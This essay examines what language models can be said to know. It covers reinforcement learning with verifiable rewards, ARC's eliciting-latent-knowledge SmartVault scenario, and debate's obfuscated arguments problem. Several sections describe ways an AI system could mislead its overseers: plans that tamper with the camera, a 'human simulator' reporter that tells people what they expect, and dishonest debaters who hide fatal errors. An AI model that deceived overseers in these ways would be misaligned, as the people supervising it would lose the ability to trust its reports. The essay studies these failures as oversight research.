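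Careful readers can still miss errors. The solution about the 900 residents is one of two that Yue and colleagues print as examples of correct reasoning. In the final attempt, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then calculates 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. Both results are 100 too low, so the errors cancel in the subtraction. The method is right, so a lenient marker might accept the solution, but a strict one would not.

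The programming results are less vulnerable to guessing because it is hard to pass a set of unit tests by luck, although Stroebl and colleagues showed that such tests accept some wrong programs. On a block of about 50 programming problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the original hadn't solved.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) recalculated coverage, counting a sample as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared an original 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a trained version that Yue and colleagues had also tested. When only the answer counted, the original model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning had to be correct too, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024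 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of samples up to 1,024. The 2025 result is especially useful because the competition took place after the original model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on the science and mathematics benchmark where Yue and colleagues had found the 9% loss.

Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding right answers encourages correct reasoning, provided that correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 20% of a model's samples contain correct reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed reasoning gives it 10% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.26. Samples with correct reasoning earn on average 0.64 more than that and flawed ones 0.16 less, so training makes correct reasoning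 more likely even though nobody checks it. The proof assumes that some samples already contain correct reasoning, so it is compatible with the view of Yue and colleagues that training makes existing solutions more frequent. Training also rewards individual flawed solutions that happen to reach the right answer. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model came to answer most of the easier training problems correctly, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

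The AIME result is harder to reconcile with Yue and colleagues' conclusion, but it depends on the judge's accuracy. Checking this many solutions by hand would have been impractical, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning of models four times its size. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to accept more wrong solutions from stronger generators, so the judge may have favored the trained model. Wen and colleagues had it judge each solution several times, and the trained model scored well even when a solution counted only if every verdict was favorable. They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand. These checks make random errors less of a concern, but repeated verdicts from one judge can share the same mistake.

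Wen and colleagues describe other conflicting results from 2025. One group found new patterns of reasoning after unusually long training, but also a loss of coverage. Another reported higher coverage at up to 1,024 samples and a lasting advantage on recent programming problems. A third found the same pattern as Yue and colleagues in mathematics but a different one on complex puzzles. The dispute seems to have continued into 2026, judging by the titles of two papers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* claims an improvement beyond the base model, while *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* challenges the idea that rewarding answers is enough to produce good reasoning.

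Part of the disagreement is about what counts as adding an answer. Suppose training raises the probability of a right answer from 1 in 1,000 to 9 in 10. If a model counts as having every answer it can usually reach in 1,000 tries, training has added nothing. But before training, someone needed an answer key or another good test to pick out the right answer, and afterwards a user who asks once will probably get it. Training has moved nearly 10 bits from the answer key into the model's parameters. Yue and colleagues have good evidence that, at a few hundred samples, this kind of training mostly makes reachable answers more likely, but that doesn't show that the original model knew those answers.

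## What an elicitation method can be asked to report

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery. A search program tries many sequences of actions, and a trained model, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after each one. People judge predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the vault carries out the highest-rated sequence.

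The search program generates plans, and the predictor and the ratings together check them. A plan that protects the diamond passes, but so does one that swaps in a fake or feeds the camera a recording. If one random plan in a million fakes the video perfectly, a search of ten plans will almost never include such a plan, but a search of ten million will include about ten.

Christiano and colleagues attribute the knowledge to the predictor. They argue that it couldn't have predicted that the camera would show a safe diamond after a robbery unless it "knew" that someone would tamper with the camera. In its simplest form, the search program tries plans by brute force, so it can find one that defeats the camera without knowing anything. In a more realistic system, trained models would suggest the plans, and Christiano and colleagues would want to elicit those models' knowledge too.

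Their argument works well for a predictor that first predicts what will happen in the room and then what the camera will record. It is weaker for one that has only learned that a certain series of memory accesses usually leaves the picture unchanged. That predictor could forecast the video without representing the camera's failure, in which case it would have no knowledge of tampering to elicit.

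To extract the predictor's knowledge, developers could add a reporter, a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation, and train it on easy cases where people are sure of the answers. But two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe. After an undetectable theft, the direct translator would answer that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator would answer that it is still on the pedestal. So even a reporter that is right every time people can check may not be reporting what the predictor knows.

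### What "knows" means here

Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of knowledge. To show that a method fails, they require an argument that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. They think a model is most likely to know this when it correctly predicts the effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

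Christiano and colleagues also list more detailed signs that a model knows a fact. The question is about something definite in the world, with effects that people roughly understand, and the model understands how people talk about it. The fact matters to the task the model was trained on. Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and this tracking is what makes the model's predictions better. This also holds in the case at hand, so the model's prediction is much more accurate than it would have been if the reporter's false answer had been true. Together these signs are strong evidence of knowledge, but Christiano and colleagues don't claim that they are necessary. They allow that a model could show all of them without really knowing, and they leave the final decision to human judgment.

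This is a more demanding test than ranking answers with a probe, which shows at most that some feature tracks correctness. It also gives an odd result if a thief makes the camera replay old video and then takes the diamond. The predictor passes the test for "Was the camera tampered with?", because its forecast would have been wrong if a working camera had shown the empty pedestal. But once the replay is running, the forecast is equally good whether or not the thief takes the diamond, so the predictor doesn't need to determine which happens. An honest reporter might have to answer "yes" about the camera and "I don't know" about the diamond, though the first answer is reason enough to reject the plan.

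Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to what they call narrow elicitation, which covers only questions that people already understand and that have clear answers. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is clearly theft, but it's unclear whether replacing its atoms one at a time over many years is. They also exclude events that people have no way to ask about. The reporter doesn't have to explain how the tampering worked, and could even attribute it to chance, as long as it doesn't output that everything is normal.

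Christiano and colleagues give the example of tiny machines in a man's brain. If the machines make him choose 7 when someone asks for a random number, the reporter may call the choice random. If they make him answer "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France, the reporter would be wrong to say that he learned it at school. They also postpone most of the work on predictors that build or consult further models, each of which could have its own knowledge.

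These limits are reasonable for finding flaws in proposed methods, since one clear failure is enough. They are less helpful for deciding whether a method has succeeded. Facts that a model can recognize but not recall are among the unclear cases, and current models have many of them.

### Questions someone has to think of

If recognizing an answer is enough to know it, an honest reporter must answer "yes" to "Was the camera tampered with?", but it doesn't have to raise the subject, so someone has to think of the right question. If the thief leaves the camera alone and puts a glass copy on the pedestal, the honest answer to the camera question is "no", and the owner would learn about the theft only by asking about the diamond too.

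General questions make this easier. Christiano and colleagues imagine an operator who could exploit any of a hundred software vulnerabilities. An overseer who asked about three of them at random would have a 3% chance of including the one the operator exploited. The general question "Does the video show what is actually happening in the room?" covers all hundred, even if the overseer understands none of them. Asking about each vulnerability separately would work poorly, because if the reporter gave a false alarm 2% of the time on each question, independently, 87% of harmless plans would set off at least one.

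But a model may recognize something under a specific description and miss it under a general one, as people do in the "dreamt" puzzle. A reporter could answer "yes" to both "Is the camera replaying yesterday's video?" and "Does the video show what is happening now?" If recognition is knowledge, the reporter knew about the replay and failed to report it when asked the general question. Overseers should therefore ask questions at several levels of detail, perhaps with another model suggesting them.

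If knowledge requires recall, the reporter must mention the replay when someone asks only "What happened last night?" This requirement is stricter for facts the model can recall, but it exempts facts the model can only recognize, because they no longer count as known. A reporter that describes a quiet night, and would have confirmed the replay only if asked about it, has withheld nothing by this standard. The exemption could be large, because the models in Calderon and Yona's tests failed to recall many of the facts they had encoded.

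For the vault, it makes more sense to require the reporter to answer correctly about anything it can recognize, and to use open questions as an additional way to find out what to ask. The owner mainly wants to avoid approving a theft, and a single "yes" when asked whether one occurred is enough to prevent that.

If the reporter must also give answers that the model could find by searching, it has to report more as the inference budget grows. Suppose it has to examine the hundred vulnerabilities one at a time, in random order, and each takes a second. It has a 10% chance of finding the right one in ten seconds and is certain to find it in a hundred. With an unlimited budget, it would also have to decode any encrypted message that the thief left in view of the camera, because trying every key would eventually work. Christiano and colleagues point out that encryption could defeat the direct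 translator as well as the human simulator.

Their formal problem statement does contain a limit, though for practical reasons. The model that answers questions must run in about the same time as the original predictor and need a similar amount of computation to train. As an account of knowledge, this would cover what the predictor works out while making its forecast, plus whatever translation fits in the remaining time. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) put a limit into the definition of belief. In their logic, an agent believes what it has explicitly learned, plus what a particular finite computation derives from it. Giving the same agent a different computation could therefore change what it believes.

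### An error nobody can locate

A model can also have good reason to believe that something is wrong without being able to recognize what it is. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem while testing debate, a method for supervising AI that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. In a debate, two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. Barnes and Christiano hoped debate would let people learn anything a model knows. In their tests, people played the debaters as well as the judge.

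Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. The debater picks a claim that would support the false answer and has about an even chance of being true, argues for it, and repeats this many times.

Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is wrong. The honest debater has other evidence that the conclusion is false, so she is sure the argument contains an error, but she can give each step only a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the error, and would need to check 950 for a 95% chance. A sound argument of the same length would look almost identical.

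The honest debater knows that the argument contains an error, but she can't say where it is or whether any particular step is wrong. If someone asks her whether step 412 is wrong, she should say "probably not", even if it is. Jack couldn't recall his neighbor's name either, but he recognized it at once when he heard it, whereas she wouldn't recognize the error's location if someone named it. She can know that an error exists without having its location stored anywhere.

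Some tests for prime numbers provide knowledge of this kind. If an odd number $n$ is prime, dividing $2^{n-1}$ by $n$ leaves a remainder of 1. For 8,051, the remainder is

$$2^{8050}\bmod 8051=2274$$

so 8,051 isn't prime and must have smaller factors. The calculation takes about a dozen squarings, and it doesn't name 83 or 97. Someone who has done only this calculation knows that there are factors without knowing what they are.

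Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 as an example, a 617-digit number that is very hard to factor. The honest debater shows that a reliable test finds it composite. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$, claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than $X$ and none greater than $X$, and concludes that it has none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. If she could always tell whether there was a factor below $X$, she could find one in about a thousand steps by repeatedly halving the range.

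Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it, so her failure to find a factor means little. But in the physics questions they studied, Barnes and Christiano could construct dishonest arguments and had no similar way to distinguish them from honest ones. An expert's confidence may come from experience with many examples, and there may be no short argument that would convince a layperson.

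*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why a model may not be able to write out its reasons either. An argument that is short when another AI judges it can become too long for the model to produce if each step must be simple enough for a person to judge. Earlier theory was more optimistic because it assumed debaters with unlimited computation. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computation to verify.

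In the vault, a planning system might give a 1,000-step argument that the diamond will be safe, while the reporter says that the camera will be tampered with. An overseer who accepts only objections that name a faulty step would go ahead with the plan. The reporter can be honest without naming the step, because it doesn't know which one is wrong. But then the overseer has to trust its one-word answer, and good answers on easy cases don't justify that trust, because a human simulator would give them too.

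### Which beliefs a computation has

Barnes and Christiano refer readers to earlier work on "ascription universality" for a definition of what a model knows. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define when a question-answering system is better informed than any simpler computation. To compare them, he needs a way to say what the computation believes.

He suggests several ways to decide what a program believes. We could take its answers at face value, or look for beliefs that would explain them. We could assume that it has a goal, in which case a chess program trying to win must believe its move is a good one. Or we could ask how its output depends on the facts. By that test, a program "knows" that 113,327 is prime if it outputs 1 for that number and would have output 0 had the number been composite. A bilingual system that answers differently in Spanish and English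 could have a separate set of beliefs for each language, just as it would have separate rows in an access table.

The prime-number example is hard to make precise, as Christiano admits, because 113,327 couldn't have been composite. Testing the program on other numbers would reveal whether it always outputs 1, but it would measure a general ability to recognize primes rather than knowledge about 113,327. Beliefs about the camera are easier to test this way because an experimenter can build one vault where the camera works and another where it fails.

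Christiano's main restriction is that ascribing a belief to a program must not involve doing the "hard work" for it. If someone tests 113,327 and then reads the result into a program's random output, the belief is theirs, not the program's.

This restriction is hard to reconcile with the later work on the vault. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published that work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A predictor might represent what is at every point in space without separately recording the diamond, so the reporter would have to search all those points for it. Christiano and colleagues warn that in the worst cases, the translation could be more complicated than the predictor itself. They would still want the reporter to report what the predictor knows, even though this would take a great deal of hard work.

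The replacement test from the previous section could help here. We give the reporter the planned actions and both parts of the video, but not the predictor's internal computation. If the reporter can still detect the tampering within its budget, it didn't need that computation. Otherwise, the computation supplied something the reporter needed, however difficult it was to translate.

Christiano requires the question-answering system to be better informed than the computation would be under any reasonable method of ascribing beliefs to it. He doesn't choose one such method, and says he has "no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief". Roughly, someone who trusts the system and hears both its estimate of some quantity and the computation's should expect the system's to be right. If the vault's overseers had such a system, they wouldn't need to settle what the predictor really knows,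 because their system would already take into account any good grounds for expecting tampering that a reasonable method ascribed to the predictor.

One commenter objected that we can't infer a computation's beliefs from its outputs without knowing how rationally it acts on them, so ascribing beliefs would amount to "prescribing" them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single correct list of a model's beliefs. Christiano's approach partly avoids it by covering every reasonable list, but he admits he can't say exactly which methods of ascribing beliefs are reasonable.

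Another commenter asked whether a program that converts GIF images to JPEG believes that one format is better. The reply was that we can ascribe any arbitrary belief to it, because such beliefs are easy to improve on. A computation is hard to improve on only when it does work that makes its beliefs accurate. The discussion also covered a theorem prover that searches through proofs at random. An overseer could fairly expect it to report a theorem whose proof it has found and checked, but not one whose proof it would only find later.
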